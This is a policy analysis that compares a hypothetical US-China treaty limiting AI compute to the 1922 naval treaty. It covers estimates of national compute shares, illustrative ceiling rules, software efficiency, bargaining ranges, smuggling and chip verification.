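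### Who has how much

The best recent estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an analysis of customs records and domestic production published on 27 October 2026. It found that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study, explains that the method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. It also puts China's share at 18 per cent by number of chips, and the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent.

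Other methods give very different answers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the share held by five American companies at 71 per cent on the same date. For production in 2026, the Hudson Institute's Feith cites an estimate of 6.89 million chips for the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei, China's main producer, measured in equivalents of the B300, a newer Nvidia chip.

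Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. It cites another estimate of about a million, which would increase the compute available to China by at least 80 per cent. The table shows how much the choice matters.

| What counts | United States | China | Ratio |
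|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added since 2022, by location | 72% of world total | 10% | 7:1 |
| The same, with rented chips raising China's total by 80% | 72% | 18% | 4:1 |
| Ownership at the end of 2025, five American companies against all Chinese ones | 71% | 5% | 14:1 |
| Production in 2026, in B300-equivalents | 6.89 million | 62,000–160,000 | 43:1 to 111:1 |

Hughes could get anything from 53 to 68 per cent for Japan by changing what he counted. For China the range is far wider, so "existing strength" would settle much less than it did in 1921.

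### Deciding which chips count

During the negotiation, a high count of China's existing chips would support its claim to a larger share, but once the treaty was in force, a low count would leave it more room to build. China would also have to decide whether to declare its smuggled chips. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date might encourage it to do so, though the United States would be rewarding violations of its own export rules.

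Some chips are hard to assign to anyone. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. They resemble the battleship Mutsu, whose completion was disputed. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count data centres under construction, as they did with half-built ships. The baseline date would need to be in the past, because a future date would encourage both sides to buy as many chips as possible beforehand.

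Third countries matter more than they did in 1922. By Epoch AI's figures, they have about 18 per cent of the compute, nearly twice China's share, and either the United States or China could rent it. The United States has already tried to set national allowances, through a 2025 rule described in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The rule strictly capped chip exports to a middle tier of countries, but the United States imposed it without their consent and later rescinded it.

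A national total is also a poor measure of the largest single project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has only about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, and does not use all of it for AI. If China put its whole 10 per cent into one project, that project would have two-thirds of Google's compute despite a national ratio of 7:1. China would have to take chips away from every other user to do this, but a treaty that ignored the possibility could give the Americans a false sense of security.

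### Three rules for the same stocks

Suppose the United States starts with 72 units and China with 10, and that without a treaty both would triple their stocks, to 216 and 30. This would take about fourteen months at the growth rate of 2.6 times a year that Epoch AI measured. The ceilings in the table are illustrations, and the last two columns compare them with the totals without a treaty.

| Rule | American ceiling | Chinese ceiling | United States gives up | China gives up |
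|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze present stocks | 72 | 10 | 144 | 20 |
| Fixed ratio of 5:1 | 100 | 20 | 116 | 10 |
| Common upper limit, set low | 30 | 30 | 186 | 0 |
| Common upper limit, set high | 72 | 72 | 144 | 0 |

A freeze would make a 7:1 American lead permanent, though it looks fair because both countries give up two-thirds of the stock of computing power they would have had. Under the fixed ratio, the United States gives up 54 per cent of its expected stock and China gives up 33 per cent. In return for giving up a larger share of its growth, the United States gets a legal ceiling on China's stock, while China's stock rises from 14 to 20 per cent of the American one.

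A low common limit would repeat Japan's demand of 1934. The United States would have to switch off 42 units already in use, and China would give up nothing. A high common limit would be easier to sign because neither country would have to scrap anything. However, American computing power would stop growing while China caught up, which would take just over two years if China could keep growing at 2.6 times a year and get the chips.

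Without American help, China probably could not get all the chips that a fixed ratio would allow it. If the United States adds 6.89 million B300-equivalents in a year, a 5:1 rule for additions would allow China about 1.38 million, and Huawei can make at most 160,000. China would need to import the other 1.2 million or leave most of its allowance unused. Even a generous ratio would therefore be worth little to China unless the agreement also gave it a right to buy chips.

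### Replacement, term and exit

A battleship served for twenty years, so the naval treaty could set ceilings that the fleets would reach in 1942. AI hardware changes much faster. Total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has more recently grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Growth has slowed since 2023, when quarterly additions rose roughly sixfold, but Epoch AI cautions that any further slowdown may only be a lull between generations of chips.

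A replacement rule would have to measure computing power in H100-equivalents and require owners to retire as much as they installed. Owners would also have to destroy the old chips. Otherwise, they could sell them to a data centre in a third country and rent them back.

The naval treaty's notice period of two years would be too long to leave a ceiling on computing power unchanged, but also too short to keep the parties safe. At the growth rate since 2022, the world's computing power would rise nearly elevenfold in two years, so a country that stayed bound while another left could fall too far behind to catch up. A treaty might, for example, run for three years, reset its ceilings every year in the same proportion, and release every party as soon as one stopped admitting inspectors. Frequent resets also have a drawback, because the parties could use each one to reopen the ratio.

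### How better software changes the ratio

Hardware is only one part of what makes an AI system capable, because better methods can produce the same ability from fewer operations. Researchers call the combination effective compute, and the ratio between two countries is:

effective ratio = hardware ratio × (leader's efficiency ÷ laggard's efficiency)

If a treaty fixes hardware at 5:1 and the smaller side's methods become twice as efficient as the larger side's, the effective ratio falls to 2.5:1. If both sides' methods improve equally, the effective ratio stays at 5:1, but both can build much more powerful systems with the chips they are allowed. A hardware ratio can therefore preserve a balance for some time without limiting how dangerous both sides' systems become.

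Methods improve quickly, so models trained with a fixed number of operations become much more capable over time, as Scher and colleagues note. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. That range overstates the effect of software, because cheaper hardware and price competition also lower costs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that small, cheap models will keep catching up quickly with the best current models.

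If methods improve threefold each year, a seven-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.9 times as much computing power. An American lead of that length would turn a hardware ratio of 5:1 into an effective ratio of 9.5:1. The lead would disappear if China learned the same methods, and methods spread more easily than chips, through published papers, job moves and theft.

Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that distillation explains why the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. This is possible, but the gap would also stay the same if both countries were improving at the same rate, and the institute is campaigning for tougher measures. Even if the paper is only partly right, a ratio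 of chips would need rules on access to the leader's models.

### How far Chinese models trail

Most estimates put the gap at less than a year. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts it at several months or more. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* quotes a policy analyst who estimates about seven months. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that it might reach nine months, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

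Test scores suggest a smaller gap. *US vs China*, a website that uses Stanford's figures, puts the leading American model 2.7 percentage points ahead in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023. The comparison comes from a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. Everyday questions probably no longer separate the best models well, so the estimates in months are more informative.

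A rough calculation shows how a country with several times the compute can have a lead of only seven months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. A country with a fifth of the hardware and the same methods then reaches the leader's present level in ln 5 ÷ ln 15 = 0.59 years, or about seven months. The close match is partly luck, since companies rather than countries train models.

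If a treaty stopped hardware from growing, only methods would improve, and by the same calculation the weaker side would need ln 5 ÷ ln 3 = 1.46 years to reach the leader's present level. An unchanged ratio of 5:1 would then mean a lag of almost eighteen months instead of seven. China might reasonably see a freeze as a longer American lead, even if the treaty let it keep its current share. Methods might also improve more slowly without new hardware for experiments, which would lengthen the lag further.

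### The bargaining range for chips

The model of the naval bargain also applies to compute. Let s be the share of the two countries' combined compute that China expects if both race. If each side would lose the equivalent of a 0.05 share by racing, both gain from a treaty that gives China a share between s − 0.05 and s + 0.05. A 5:1 treaty gives China one sixth, or 0.167.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, provides forecasts for the model. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, under looser and stricter American controls. The forecast ratio for 2030 is 5:1 or 3:1 with looser controls and 17:1 or 5:1 with stricter ones, depending in each case on how well China expands its own chip production.

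| Forecast for 2030 | China's share, s | Acceptable treaties | 5:1 treaty (0.167) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:1, strict controls and weak Chinese production | 0.056 | 0.006–0.106 | United States would rather race |
| 5:1, strict controls and strong production, or loose controls and weak production | 0.167 | 0.117–0.217 | Both gain |
| 3:1, loose controls and strong production | 0.250 | 0.200–0.300 | China would rather race |

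A treaty is possible in every row if both governments believe the same forecast. If the United States instead expects 17:1 and China expects 3:1, the United States would offer China no better than about 8:1, and China would accept no worse than 4:1. No ratio would satisfy both unless their combined costs of racing rose from 0.10 to at least 0.19.

Such a disagreement is easy to imagine, because each side can find support for its hopes. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. It estimates that Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* urges the United States to tighten its controls and secure a commanding lead. However, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*,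 from the forum LessWrong, gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, once China masters the most advanced chip-making machines and American data centres run short of electricity.

The model also assumes that a sixth of the compute is worth about a sixth of the prize. This may be wrong if AI systems learn to build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether that would give the front-runner a decisive lead or only speed up progress gradually. If the lead is decisive, a 5:1 ratio might give the weaker side almost nothing, and each government would have a strong reason to break the treaty just before AI reached that threshold. But a shared fear of losing control of such systems would make racing less attractive and widen the range again. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic makes a version of this argument, holding that the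 United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too.

### What could replace the fortification clause

Kato Tomosaburo accepted 60 per cent because the freeze on bases made Japan's smaller fleet safer near home. Distance offers no similar protection in AI, since an attack run from a data centre in Virginia can reach a network in Shanghai as easily as a network in Ohio. To compensate the country with less compute, an agreement would have to limit what the leader did with its compute or give the other country something of value.

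| Possible clause | What China would get | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the leader's deployments | Less exposure to American AI in war or espionage | Illustration |
| Guaranteed chip sales up to the ceiling | Hardware it cannot yet make | Illustration, based on export proposals |
| Supervised access to American data centres | Compute without ownership | Rhodium Group models it as a policy; its use in a treaty is an illustration |
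| Access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses | A share of the benefits | Proposed by Scher and colleagues for countries that join their agreement |

A limit on deployments most closely resembles the naval clause. The United States could, for instance, agree not to connect its most capable models to systems for attacking Chinese military command networks. It would keep its chips, as it kept its battleships, but give up one of their most threatening uses. Such a limit would be harder to verify than the naval clause, because satellites can detect a new dock at Guam but not the software a military command is running.

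Chip sales are easier to check and could be very valuable to China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and uses the figure to argue against selling them. Washington would want a large concession in return, and China might offer one by accepting a ceiling on its computing power and letting inspectors check it.

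Beijing might not want the chips on those terms. The stockpile in Hong Kong suggests that it already turns some away, and Rhodium Group says that China is trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant. Rented access would appeal even less, because the United States could cut it off in a crisis. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' use of American chips in overseas data centres. Renting appeals to the Americans mainly because they could withdraw access, but that makes the offer much weaker for China than the naval clause was for Japan, which it protected for as long as the treaty lasted.

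### Checking chips and what they do

Outsiders already know a lot about Chinese chips. Epoch AI used satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI expects the centre to reach 141,000 by early 2028. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes another check, which compares estimated chip sales with the supply of the memory, packaging and silicon wafers needed to make the chips.

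Smuggled chips are harder to count. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates the total in two ways, one using evidence of chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other using evidence of their resale in China. The two estimates overlap, but their combined range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

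That uncertainty is large enough to undermine a treaty. The median estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents. If the United States had 75 per cent of Stanford's world total of 17.1 million, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power at the end of 2025 was about 6.5:1. With the lowest smuggling estimate it was 8:1, and with the highest it was 4.4:1. By contrast, the naval powers argued over whether a cruiser was a tenth too heavy. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China as lower bounds because there is so little public information about Chinese computing.

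Chips that report their location could help to enforce a ceiling on stocks. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest in them among American policymakers, after smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in two years, by one estimate. However, older chips may lack the feature, and a chip's location does not show what it is doing.

Limits on how chips are used would need much more intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who had continuous physical access to the chips and could tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They hope tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips will later reduce the need for visits. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest chips that stop after a set number of operations or need a renewable licence, but admit some of this hardware is not ready. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret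 recommendations for AI policy* includes faster work on verification technology for agreements between parties that distrust each other.

If a treaty limited only the number of chips each party held, inspectors could count them without seeing the models or the data. The parties would then have less reason to fear that inspections would expose their secrets, a fear that has often prevented arms control.

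### Private owners and civilian users

A navy owned its battleships, and its government could order them scrapped. Private companies own most AI chips, and the owner is often not the user. OpenAI, for example, gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI began tracking owners and users separately in September 2026 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A ratio treaty would have to bind both owners and users, and Congress would have to decide who would bear the cost of chips that companies had bought legally but could no longer run.

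Ceilings would also affect people outside the AI race. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading developers. When Britain scrapped the Lion, no business lost a service it relied on, but under the low common limit in the example, American companies would have to switch off 58 per cent of their present compute, including chips that serve hospitals, banks and shops.

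If negotiators exempted chips that only ran existing models for civilian customers, inspectors would have to check how those chips were used, because the same chips can train new models. Simply counting chips avoids such inspections.
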